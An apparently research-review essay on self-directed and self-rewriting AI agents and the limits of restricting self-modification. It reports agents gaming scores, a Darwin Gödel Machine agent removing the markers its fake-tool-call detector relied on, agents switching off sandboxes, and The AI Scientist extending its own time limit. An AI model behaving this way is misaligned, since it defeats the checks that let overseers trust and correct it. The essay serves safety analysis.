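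The projects that models choose may depend on how empty the setting is. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave ten models access to records in public service scenarios without assigning them a task. The agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs, but 80.3 per cent of runs were idle and only 18.7 per cent produced a document or other product or took up a self-chosen task. The agents said they needed an instruction in 32.4 per cent of runs, compared with 1.2 per cent in a sandbox without the public service context. When the researchers assigned a task, 86 per cent of runs produced something, but the agents read the records in only half of them. A setting that resembles a workplace seems to make models wait for instructions, so what a model chooses to do in an empty sandbox is a poor guide to what it will do in an office.

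Comparing models from different companies also does not show which part of their training matters. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by measuring the same model before and after further training. It placed agents in three environments with no assigned task, gave them 100 steps, and counted how many of the important places, objects and situations they discovered. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, found 28.5 per cent on average before reinforcement learning on assigned tasks and 18.8 per cent afterwards. The training had made it less inclined, or less able, to explore without a task.

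### Research agents that choose their own methods

Research agents in practical use rarely get as much freedom as Szeider's. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train undesirable behaviour out of other models. The researchers chose ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). They also set the tests for success and the limits on data and computing, and the agents chose the methods within those limits.

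Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research that other agents had compiled, along with a leaderboard of results so far. The agent then ranked a few candidate methods, wrote up the top one, trained the target model for about half an hour and received a score. Every attempt began with a fresh context, but a memory file recorded what the agent had already tried.

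Chen and colleagues tested whether people choose better starting points than AI agents do. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, gave one idea to each of 30 runs, and let another 30 runs choose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. This suggests that an agent with a clear score to improve gains little from a person telling it where to begin. It does not show that human ideas are worthless, because both groups had read the same literature and could switch to another approach.

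The agents' choices were often narrow. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the target model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power-seeking, 95 per cent trained it to prefer some responses over others. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, which could have influenced the agents through their training, through the survey they read, or through both. To measure the spread of ideas over time, they sorted the methods into families and calculated the Shannon entropy:

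*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of methods in family *i*. *H* is 0 bits if every method belongs to one family and 2 bits if the methods are spread evenly over four. A split of 98 to 2 between two families gives 0.14 bits. Across the ten failures, diversity stayed roughly flat, declining slightly, while the scores kept rising, so better scores did not come with broader exploration.

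Narrow choices do not necessarily come from fixed habits. On two of the failures, the agents switched from one type of training to another when the second performed better. Chen and colleagues also pushed agents away from their usual methods with a rule that accepted only ideas a language model judged novel enough. On sycophancy, the winning method scored 64 for novelty with this rule and 39 without it. On power-seeking, the scores were 66 and 42. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, so by this measure the agents were at least as original as people even without the rule. However, the judge was also a language model and may have applied the same standard of novelty as the agents. In a separate audit of behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

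In this set-up, people wrote the standard of success, the literature shaped which methods the agents thought of, and the agents chose which ones to keep based on results. Even when agents cheated, they were trying to score well on the written standard. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

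Most research questions have no single score by which to judge an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked it to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The original authors supplied the questions without hints and later graded the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments.

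The agents proposed hypotheses that resembled the authors' own first approaches, but they were much worse at deciding which to pursue. The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods and explore for 42 hours, but it settled on one method after about five hours, when a quick test of the first looked promising. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas and dropped them after small, weak experiments, so each ended up with one of its less interesting options. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same faults.

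In their reviews, other AI systems had pointed out many of the problems, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until they could call the paper "honest". They may have replaced the standard they were given, a paper worth publishing, with one they could meet. If so, training probably contributed, since both agents made the same change independently. They may also have simply failed to meet the original standard, and two papers are too few to tell.

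Kirgis and colleagues' agents thus favoured hypotheses similar to the authors' but differed from them on when to give one up. The agents may have favoured similar hypotheses because they knew the same literature, or because these were the obvious ideas to try. In both this experiment and Chen and colleagues' study, people had already chosen the question, so no agent had to decide which problem in its field most deserved attention.

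### Whose taste it is

A model that absorbed its preferences from human writing may seem no more independent than AM was. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) makes the related objection that current agents explore "stochastically" rather than curiously, because a language model in use draws its output from a distribution set by its trained weights, given the text in its context. The paper would reserve "curiosity" for systems that meet several conditions to some degree, and in open-ended work it also requires the agent to originate what to investigate. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that sets its own tasks, but says such agents are bounded in their implementation and only appear to choose their own goals.

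The designers may not have chosen these preferences either. A company can train a model on text without deciding that it should explore the ship of Theseus when it has no assigned task. This argument is less convincing for preferences that follow from what developers reward. Szeider suspects that GPT-5 and o3 took up projects because their training had biased them towards completing tasks, and a developer who rewards completed tasks could have predicted this.

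Both sides are partly right, because a preference can come from outside the system and still surprise its designers. The surprise matters more than the origin to anyone trying to predict what the system will investigate. An outside origin also doesn't settle whether the preference is the system's own. A historian learns what makes a good question from teachers and books, but most people would still call that judgment hers, partly because she can test it against what she finds and change it.

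Such changes are possible even with fixed weights. The weights determine how the model responds to a given text, but the text changes as the agent adds results and notes. Similarly, an editable table changed the survey robot's choice while its program stayed locked. Chen and colleagues' agents revised their preferences among methods to raise a score that people had chosen, so they did not revise the standard itself.

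A trained preference is therefore best treated as distinct from a self-formed criterion. A training program produced it before the system began its work, so the system did not develop it through that work, even though designers did not write it in. The clearest self-formed criteria are still the preference for red boxes and EURISKO's rule for ship designs, and both came from systems that changed part of themselves as they learned.

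Researchers could test whether a frozen language model develops a new standard for choosing what to investigate by giving two copies notes from different research histories and asking both to rank the same new questions. If the rankings differed, and the difference vanished once the researchers erased the notes, the earlier research would have caused it. But the copies might differ only in what they believed. For example, a survey robot that has read about floods in a cave will rank the cave lower while still using the same standard of usefulness. To rule this out, the researchers would have to give both copies the same facts about every option and see whether they still disagreed.

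## Agents that rewrite part of their own code, 2023–2026

EURISKO wrote code too poorly to improve its own control loops. Language models write much better code, and since 2023 researchers have used them to build agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. These agents give some idea of what happens when designers partly lift the ban on self-modification, and which parts of the system they still lock.

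The agents follow the same loop. An agent attempts some tasks, and a language model examines the record to work out what went wrong, then proposes and writes a change to the agent's code. The system tests the new version and keeps or discards it. These systems rely on test results, whereas the original Gödel machine would have required a proof before any rewrite. Unlike ordinary debugging, the loop can also change the code that makes later changes.

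The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and three co-authors introduced in 2023, is one of the simplest examples. It starts with an improver, a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is also a program, the researchers could run it on itself. They scored each new improver by how well the programs it improved scored. With GPT-4 as the model, the improver rewrote itself to use more elaborate search methods and got better at improving other programs, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 it got worse.

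### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a larger system that started with one coding agent and kept an archive of its descendants. The first agent combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with frozen weights, and a small Python program with two tools, one for running commands and one for displaying or overwriting whole files. The agents worked on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems to repair, or on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

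In each cycle, the system chooses a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. It then uses a fixed prompt to give a model the parent's code, the log of the parent's work on one task, the repair the parent wrote, and the results of tests the parent could not see at the time. The model has to propose one improvement to the parent's general coding ability, worded as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out this request on its own code, which produces a new agent.

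In one such cycle, the parent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. Its offspring, agent 24, had a command that replaced a single passage and made no change if the passage was missing or occurred more than once. The parent also wrote five tests for the new command. Another attempt at the same improvement let the agent edit by line number or by word, and cancelled any edit that changed too much of the file. Different versions of one idea can perform very differently, so the system benefits from trying several.

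The system tests each new agent on ten tasks, and on 50 more if it shows that it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and ranks in the top two gets another 140. Any agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Many later agents descended from agent 24. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents.

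After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, the best agents did much better than the first one:

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the best agent from the SWE-bench run | 14.2% | 28.9% |

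The last three rows suggest that the improvements lay in tools and working methods that also helped other models and on other tasks. Some of the gain on the tasks used during the search is probably luck, because the system picks the best of many noisy scores. The best agent solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 Polyglot tasks the system used to compare agents, but 30.7 per cent of the full set.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent made every change to later agents' code. This version improved at first and then gained little, so part of the benefit came from letting modified agents make further changes.

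### A perfect score for an unsolved problem

The same system produced a clear failure when the researchers gave it a different goal, which was to stop faked tool use. With a very long context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text, without using the tool. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect the invented tool calls, the researchers had the scaffold add special markers to its record of every real call. If a marker turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent scored up to 1 for avoiding this on three SWE-bench tasks, and up to 2 if it also used tools whenever it called the model.

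Over 150 cycles, agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2.0 by legitimate means. Its lineage had improved the logging and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Agent 114 scored the full 2.0 after only two changes, but it still invented tool calls. One of the changes had removed the markers that the detector looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the invented calls went undetected.

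The edit may have been an accident that happened to score well, as H59 was in EURISKO. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and the comment with the edit described it as a switch to a structured format. But Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the detector's code. Accidents alone would not explain that difference, though the paper gives no rates.

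The detector was locked throughout, but it failed because it relied on markers that the agent's own program wrote, and the agent could edit that program. As with H59, a ban on self-modification would have prevented the edit but left the record itself unprotected.

### Rewriting the improver as well

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed prompt for deciding what to improve. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, had already tried to do without such a fixed part. Let π be the agent's policy for solving tasks, *I* its procedure for improving that policy, *r* its latest score and *g* the goal in its prompt. An agent with a fixed improvement procedure updates itself by

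π<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *I*(π<sub>*t*</sub>, *r*<sub>*t*</sub>)

while a Gödel Agent updates both parts:

π<sub>*t*+1</sub>, *I*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *I*<sub>*t*</sub>(π<sub>*t*</sub>, *I*<sub>*t*</sub>, *r*<sub>*t*</sub>, *g*)

The *I* in the second formula has a subscript because it can change at every step. While it runs, the agent inspects its own code in memory, replaces parts of it, measures its score and calls itself again, but the weights stay the same.

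Using GPT-3.5, the agent started with a simple prompt to reason step by step and eventually scored 64.2 per cent on mathematics problems in several languages. The best rival, which used a fixed improvement procedure, scored 53.4 per cent. On three other benchmarks the agent led by 1.5 points or less. In a number puzzle called the Game of 24, it tried and failed six times to improve how it used the language model, then replaced the part that used the model with an ordinary search algorithm and solved every puzzle.

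An unrestricted version reached 90.6 per cent on the mathematics problems. Yin and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the agent's decision, in some tasks, to ask more powerful models such as GPT-4o for help, which they describe as spontaneous. Getting this help was therefore an unanticipated sub-goal, at least in its details, although the researchers had given the agent a tool for calling language models. The help also gave the agent much of the benefit of new weights without changing its own, so locking an agent's weights does little to limit its abilities if it can use other models.

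Being able to rewrite all of its own code made the agent less reliable. In 100 runs on the mathematics problems, its score dropped temporarily in 92, it ended up worse than it began in 14, and it crashed in four. The crashes typically happened when the agent broke the code it used to improve itself. EURISKO's control loops had the same weakness, and in both cases locking that code might have helped the system improve.

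*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) combines the freedom to rewrite any part of an agent's code with the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. A hyperagent is one editable program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies the program. The meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code, and it can also rewrite itself. This ability matters most outside programming, because getting better at a task like judging research papers may not make an agent better at editing itself, as getting better at coding probably does.

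The researchers tested this on two such tasks. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. In the other, it wrote a reward function for training a four-legged robot, with jumping as the final test. The table shows median scores from five runs.

| System | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
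| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to the tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the improvement, because the starting agent failed by not giving its answers in the required format rather than because the model knew nothing about papers. The system's lead over the hand-adapted version is not statistically significant. Still, the system matched an improvement procedure that people had tailored to each task, and it did much worse with a frozen meta agent.

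A later test measured the effects of the meta agent and the task agent separately. The researchers gave hyperagents from these runs 50 attempts to build a grader for mathematical proofs, with their meta agents held fixed. The complete hyperagents gained 0.630, compared with 0.620 when only the meta agent was transferred, 0.100 when only the task agent was transferred, and nothing when neither was. Most of what carried over was skill at making changes. The meta agents had written code to track scores across generations and store notes about what had worked, though they had not been instructed to do either. These are sub-goals of improving the score, and they are useful for almost any task.

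### Letting the evaluator change

In all the systems described so far, people supply the score. That is hard to do for work such as writing papers, which has no automatic test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system that improves AI evaluators along with the agents they judge. For example, agents that write papers evolve alongside reviewers, and agents that write proofs evolve alongside graders.

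A system that could change its evaluator freely could adopt a lenient one. To prevent this, the researchers divide the search into periods and freeze the evaluator during each one. At the end of each period, challengers compete with the evaluator on a fixed set of examples that people or objective tests have already judged, and the best performer becomes the evaluator for the next period. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, since it cannot fairly compare those scores with new ones.

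The comparison also guards against replacing an evaluator with a challenger that has done well by luck. The system ranks an evaluator with *S* correct judgements and *F* wrong ones by a low percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*), which describes how accurate the evaluator might be. Suppose a challenger is right 8 times out of 10 and the present evaluator 70 times out of 100. At the fifth percentile, the challenger gets about 0.53 and the present evaluator about 0.62, so the challenger needs more evidence to replace the present evaluator, despite its higher success rate.

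Iacob and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a low level of reasoning effort and added an evolving AI code reviewer to the usual tests. The best agent solved 82.1 per cent of unseen coding tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for a search with frozen evaluators. With more reasoning effort, the figures were 85.7 per cent against 78.6 and 82.1. All these rates are multiples of 1/28, so the lead at low effort may be as small as two tasks.

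A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the papers by the best evolved writer, compared with 21.8 per cent for the search with frozen evaluators. One of the four came from the evolving system, but the other three also accepted more of its papers. No person assessed the papers, so the result shows that the writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but not whether the papers were better research.

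AI reviewers also favoured AI writing. The reviewer from the search with frozen evaluators accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To correct this, the researchers rewarded each new reviewer for rejecting machine-written papers that its predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 29 to 31 per cent of papers by the evolved writers and 32 per cent of the human ones. The rates were close partly because it was strict with the human papers, half of which the conferences had accepted. Equal rates would be the right outcome only if the two groups of papers were equally good.

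The proof-writing results are also mixed. The best evolved prover averaged slightly more than a human-designed system, 4.33 out of 7 against 4.07, but earned full marks on fewer proofs, 48.3 per cent against 55.0. Its lead in the average mark disappeared without the evolved grader on the panel.

### What each system may change

| System | Weights | Scaffold | Improvement procedure | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
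| Self-Taught Optimizer | Fixed | Editable | Editable | Fixed |
| Gödel Agent | Fixed, but the unrestricted version could call stronger models | Editable | Editable | Supplied by the researchers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Fixed | Editable | The code that makes changes is editable; the prompt that proposes them and the choice of parent are fixed | Fixed |
| Hyperagents | Fixed | Editable | Editable, except the choice of parent in the main experiments | Fixed |
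| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Fixed | Editable | The meta agent is editable; the search program is fixed | AI evaluators are editable; the reference examples and the scoring program are fixed |

None of these systems changed its own weights, partly because training a large model costs far more than editing a Python program. Zhang and colleagues write that they kept the evaluator, the task data and the choice of parent outside a hyperagent's reach for different reasons: safety, preventing gaming of the score, and keeping the runs comparable.

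Even the Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose reviewers can change, cannot change the reference examples that decide which reviewer wins. It also mixes the evaluator with the agent more than the table suggests. In its main coding run, 83 per cent of accepted changes affected code that the programmer and the reviewer shared, so one edit could alter both the work and how it was judged. The reference examples prevent the programmer and the reviewer from drifting together towards easy approval.

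### How the systems choose what to change

Choosing the next change involves deciding which agent to work on and what to do to it. In the main Hyperagents experiments, a fixed formula makes the first of these decisions. An agent with score α and *n* working offspring gets the weight

*w* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−10(α − *m*)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *m* is the average score of the three best agents. The system picks parents at random, in proportion to their weights. Suppose *m* is 0.50:

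| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Working offspring | 4 | 0 |
| First factor | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Second factor | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Weight | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The system is more likely to pick agent B, despite its lower score, because no agent has been built from it yet. Once B has two working offspring, its weight falls to 0.09 and A becomes the slightly more likely choice. Like AM's priority formula, this formula can redirect the search many times without itself changing.

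Zhang and colleagues also let the hyperagents edit the formula, starting from purely random choice. In all five runs, the hyperagents soon wrote rules that combined an agent's score with a bonus for having few offspring. Some later added bonuses for variety or explored more when progress stalled. The average test score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the hyperagents' rules and 0.532 with the formula above, but none of these differences is statistically significant.

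The hyperagents thus wrote their own criterion for deciding where to look next, but they had reinvented upper confidence bounds, a well-known family of rules that probably appeared in the model's training data. They adopted the criterion to raise their score under a scoring rule they could not change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed prompt that requests one general coding improvement to the chosen agent. In the other systems, the model decides what to do to the agent, guided by code that the system may rewrite. One hyperagent's notes on paper review show how it developed a criterion. Generation 55 had predicted 63 per cent of decisions correctly, but the hyperagent described it as too harsh. It described generation 64 as having the best balance, although that generation had predicted only 61 per cent correctly. After generation 66 accepted 94 per cent of papers and its accuracy fell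 to 52 per cent, the hyperagent set itself a target of rejecting 55 to 65 per cent of papers.

The researchers scored accuracy and had not asked for any particular rejection rate, so the target rejection rate is a good candidate for a self-formed criterion. The notes show that it came from the agent's own results, not directly from its training. It was still a means to accuracy, and because the researchers picked this example to illustrate how the memory worked, it is weak evidence of how common such criteria are. The hyperagent had written the program for storing notes, which counts as changing its scaffold, but the target was only an entry in a file. An agent barred from changing its code could have written the same entry if its designers had given it a place to store notes.

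### Dropped safeguards and longer time limits

Besides gaming a score, a self-rewriting agent can disable its safeguards. Zelikman and his co-authors checked how often the Self-Taught Optimizer's proposals switched off the sandbox, a barrier that keeps untested code away from the rest of the computer. With GPT-4, 0.42 per cent of 10,000 proposals did so. Adding a warning about the danger did not lower the rate, which was then 0.46 per cent. These rates are low, but the risk accumulates over a long search. If each proposal independently has a 0.42 per cent chance of switching off the sandbox, the chance that at least one does so passes one half after about 165 proposals.

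The AI Scientist, a program that the Japanese company Sakana AI released in 2024 to carry out and write up machine-learning research, gave a clearer example of a sub-goal. When an experiment ran past its time limit, the program tried to edit the code to extend the limit, instead of making the experiment faster. Sakana had intended the limit as a constraint, but it was set in code that the program could edit. The edit served the program's assigned task, since more time would help it finish the experiment. In another run, the program edited its code so that the script kept restarting itself. Sakana described these incidents individually and did not report how often they occurred.

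The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in a sandbox with strict time limits, and Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour apart from the gamed score. Their agents had a narrow task and little access to anything outside it, so the result, though reassuring about those experiments, is not very informative about how an agent with internet access and broad permissions would behave.

### Whether unwanted behaviour needs a change of code

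*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared four ways agents change themselves as they work: further training of the model, accumulated memory, new tools, and changes to the workflow that organises their steps. The researchers measured safety before and after these changes and found safety problems with all four.

Memory is the most useful of the four for separating behaviour from code, because it can change while the weights and the program stay the same. In one test, a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4 per cent to 54.4 per cent after it had built up a memory of earlier work. The paper also describes a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings, and that begins offering customers refunds they have not asked for. Its designers wanted satisfied customers and used ratings to measure satisfaction, but the agent's records alone were enough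 for it to find an easy way to raise the ratings.

Tools fall between memory and code. An agent that writes a script for one job and reuses it for another has added to its abilities without editing its original program. Any security flaw in the script will affect every later task that uses it. Further training and changes to the workflow are closer to self-modification in the usual sense, and a ban on changing the weights and the scaffold would cover both.

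These results are fairly good evidence that unwanted behaviour does not require a change of code, but they do not show how much a change of code adds. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same agent the same tasks with and without permission to edit its scaffold, keep its memory and tools the same, and count the sub-goals that nobody had asked for. None of the papers on self-rewriting agents described here reports such a comparison. The versions with a frozen meta agent come closest, but the agents they produced still received new code, and the researchers compared how well they performed, not how often they misbehaved.

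## What restricting code modification secures, and what it leaves open

Without such a comparison, designers considering a code restriction have to judge it by what it blocks, what it leaves open and what drawbacks it has, all of which depend on which part of the system it covers.

| Restriction | What it prevents | What can still change | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Removing its own time limits, or breaking its own control code | Weights, notes, tools | The system cannot repair its own bugs |
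| Fixed weights | Shifts in habits or goals through further training | Notes, tools, scaffold | The system learns only what fits in its notes and context |
| Fixed evaluator | Adopting an easier standard | The ways it earns a high score, including cheating | A badly chosen standard stays in force |
| No lasting memory | Carrying bad habits from one session to the next | Anything within a session | The system repeats old mistakes and cannot do long tasks |
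| No building of successors | Handing its work or aims to a new system | The system itself, unless another rule locks it | The system cannot help with much AI research, including safety research |
| Human approval of each change | Changes that a reviewer recognises as harmful | Anything the reviewer lets through | Reviewers' time, and slower repairs |

A system under all six restrictions could still form sub-goals, because planning needs only temporary working space. The restrictions also preserve faults, such as the parcel robot's trained habit of seeking windows instead of recipients. A ban on building successors would have prevented Chen and colleagues' agents from training other models to be less deceptive.

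How serious these drawbacks are depends on who the lock restricts. If only the designers can retrain the robot, they can still correct the fault. If they have built the weights into a chip that nobody can rewrite, they have to replace the chip. Most designers will want a lock that restricts only the system, but the system may then still persuade them to make a change, as Omohundro foresaw.

### Improvement from outside the system

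A system that can't change its own code can still benefit from learning. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI systems, unlike people, can perform tasks without learning from them, and can acquire a skill by downloading it. Suppose a company runs 100 parcel robots with fixed weights. Each night the robots send their records to a central office, which trains a new version, tests it and installs it in all of them. Each robot then benefits from the experience of the other 99 without ever changing itself.

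Drexler's main point is that developing a capability means building a system that has it, and the builder need not change in the process. He thinks "self modification" is a poor default model of how AI improves, because central development can pool data from many copies and test each upgrade before release. A ban on self-modification would therefore still allow the usual way of building better systems. If AI systems did all the central development work, the robots they upgrade could improve as fast as robots that rewrite themselves.

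Drexler sees this separation as an advantage because the systems that act in the world can stay stable, and people can inspect each upgrade before those systems receive it. But the separation protects people only if they do inspect the upgrades, and if the system that develops the upgrades has no harmful aims of its own. Drexler also lists the risk that such development services could make dangerous agents easier to build.

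### What human approval can catch

Human approval seems to offer a compromise, since the system can still improve while a person blocks the bad changes. How well this works depends on what the reviewer notices. Using GPT-4, the Self-Taught Optimizer would more likely than not propose switching off its sandbox at least once in about 165 proposals. If a reviewer caught nine out of ten such attempts, it would take about 1,650 proposals before one more likely than not got through. Reviewing that many at ten minutes each would take 275 hours.

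Switching off a sandbox is fairly easy to spot, but a reviewer may approve a long series of edits that each look harmless and still end up with a system that nobody would have approved as a whole. An automatic check would be faster and unaffected by fatigue, but there is a mathematical limit on what such checks can do.

### Rice's theorem and the checks it permits

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no general procedure can always determine correctly from a program's text whether the program has it.

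The proof relies on Turing's earlier result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever output the command "unlock the lift". Take any program *P* and write a new program that runs *P*, discards its output, and then outputs the command. The new program outputs the command only if *P* finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether *P* finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Similar constructions work for the other properties.

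Strictly, the theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could check them all. But even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, which is too many to check in practice.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) applies the theorem to a system that searches all possible programs for a better version of itself. Such a system cannot reliably test each candidate for a property such as being very intelligent. The paper adds that programs written for a specific purpose avoid this problem. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove properties of a particular one.

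Designers can take advantage of this by allowing only changes they know how to check. Suppose the survey robot's rule is to multiply a site's usefulness, novelty and cost each by its own weight, add the first two results and subtract the third. The robot may change only the weights, which must be whole numbers from 0 to 10. This allows 11<sup>3</sup> = 1,331 rules. If usefulness, novelty and cost are also scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are 1,331 kinds of site, and a computer can try every rule on every kind in about 1.8 million short calculations. If the designers insist that a site with the maximum cost must never get a positive total, the 286 rules that weight cost at least as heavily as usefulness and novelty combined will pass, and the robot can choose freely among them.

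A check can also cover a wider range of changes if it rejects any change it cannot settle, although it will then reject some good ones. Some useful checks concern only the text of an edit, so Rice's theorem does not apply to them. For example, it is easy to check whether an edit touches a protected file. But a file can stop working as intended without being changed, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector did.

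Yampolskiy asks whether some code, such as the encoded goals and the part that verifies changes, should stay the same in every version. He compares such code to stretches of DNA that related species share. A proof of safety applies only to the code it was written for, so every edit requires a new proof. He suspects that slightly modified code is easier to prove safe than entirely new code. If he is right, locking the core and keeping edits small would make each new version easier to check.

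Someone still has to decide what to check. Yampolskiy gives the example of choosing between two versions of a program, one better at chess and the other at poker, where neither is simply an improvement on the other. He also warns that bugs too minor to affect performance may accumulate unnoticed from version to version until the system fails.

### A limit on the models an agent can reach

An agent that keeps changing itself until it passes its tests may have learned little beyond the tests. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out when such an agent is still guaranteed to learn from a limited amount of data. They measure the flexibility, or capacity, of a class of models by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the class can sort into two groups in every possible way.

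Suppose the survey robot has to predict from a cave's depth alone whether the cave is worth a visit. If its model lets the verdict change at most once as depth increases, it can fit any verdicts on two caves. It cannot fit three if the middle cave's verdict differs from the other two, so its VC dimension is 2. A model whose verdict can change up to nine times can fit any verdicts on ten caves, so its VC dimension is 10. It would fit ten verdicts perfectly even if they were decided by coin toss, and would then be right about half the time on new caves.

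The agent in Wang and colleagues' own example makes its model more flexible whenever this raises its score. They therefore look beyond the model the agent has now, to the whole collection of models it could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes. They prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if, for some finite number *K*,

VC dimension of all reachable models together ≤ *K*

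The guarantee is that, with enough examples, the agent will probably find a model nearly as good as the best one in the collection, whatever process generates the examples. Limiting the capacity of each version separately does not secure this guarantee. If each version of a robot has only one fixed rule, each has a capacity of zero, but if the robot can swap that rule for any other, the collection has unlimited capacity.

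The bound also affects how far test results can mislead. With *n* test examples and a chance δ that the guarantee fails, the gap between measured and true error is at most roughly

√((*K* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*)

multiplied by a constant. The table sets the constant to 1 for illustration, with 1,000 examples and δ = 5 per cent.

| How often the verdict can change with depth | *K* | Possible gap between measured and true error |
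|---|---|---|
| Once | 2 | 0.07 |
| 9 times | 10 | 0.11 |
| 99 times | 100 | 0.32 |
| 999 times | 1,000 | 1.00 |

Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so a gap of 1.00 guarantees nothing. An agent could reach that gap by allowing its model one more change of verdict at a time, without any single step looking reckless.

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent should accept a change only if it passes two "gates". The new model must belong to a family whose capacity is at most a preset limit *K*, and its error on separate examples must fall by at least twice the possible gap between measured and true error, plus a margin. Suppose *K* is 10 and the margin is 0.02. With 1,000 examples, the measured error has to fall by about 0.25, so an agent with an error of 0.30 would have to reach 0.05 in one step. With 100,000 examples, a fall of 0.043 is enough. The rule blocks many real improvements when data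 are scarce, but every change it accepts very probably lowers the true error by at least 0.02.

Wang and colleagues recommend capping the range of models an agent can reach, which is different from banning changes to its code. Under the cap, an agent may switch to another training method if the range stays the same. New tools, larger networks and stored memories can all widen the range, so the cap has to cover their combined effect, and it applies even to an agent with fixed weights if its memory grows. The rule that enforces the cap also needs protection, since an agent that could edit the rule might have a reason to weaken it. They suggest making the rule unchangeable, having something outside the agent enforce it, or allowing only changes that preserve the cap. They do not claim to have fully solved the problem of keeping the enforcement itself secure.

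The theorem applies a standard result about learning to a new collection of models, so its contribution is more in identifying what to limit than in the mathematics. It assumes that examples come independently from an unchanging source, but an agent that acts in the world often changes what it will see next. Large neural networks also tend to predict well despite having far more capacity than such guarantees allow, so an agent that exceeds the bound loses the guarantee but does not necessarily fail. The theorem also does not cover goals, so it does not rule out the window-seeking robot, which might learn very accurately where the windows are.

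Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, warn that a system might edit itself until people can no longer correct it. In their example, a system learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually gives the corrections less weight. If each correction at first removes half of what remains of an unwanted tendency, three remove 87.5 per cent of it. Once the system has reduced the effect to 1 per cent per correction, three remove only about 3 per cent. Its performance on the task might look the same throughout.

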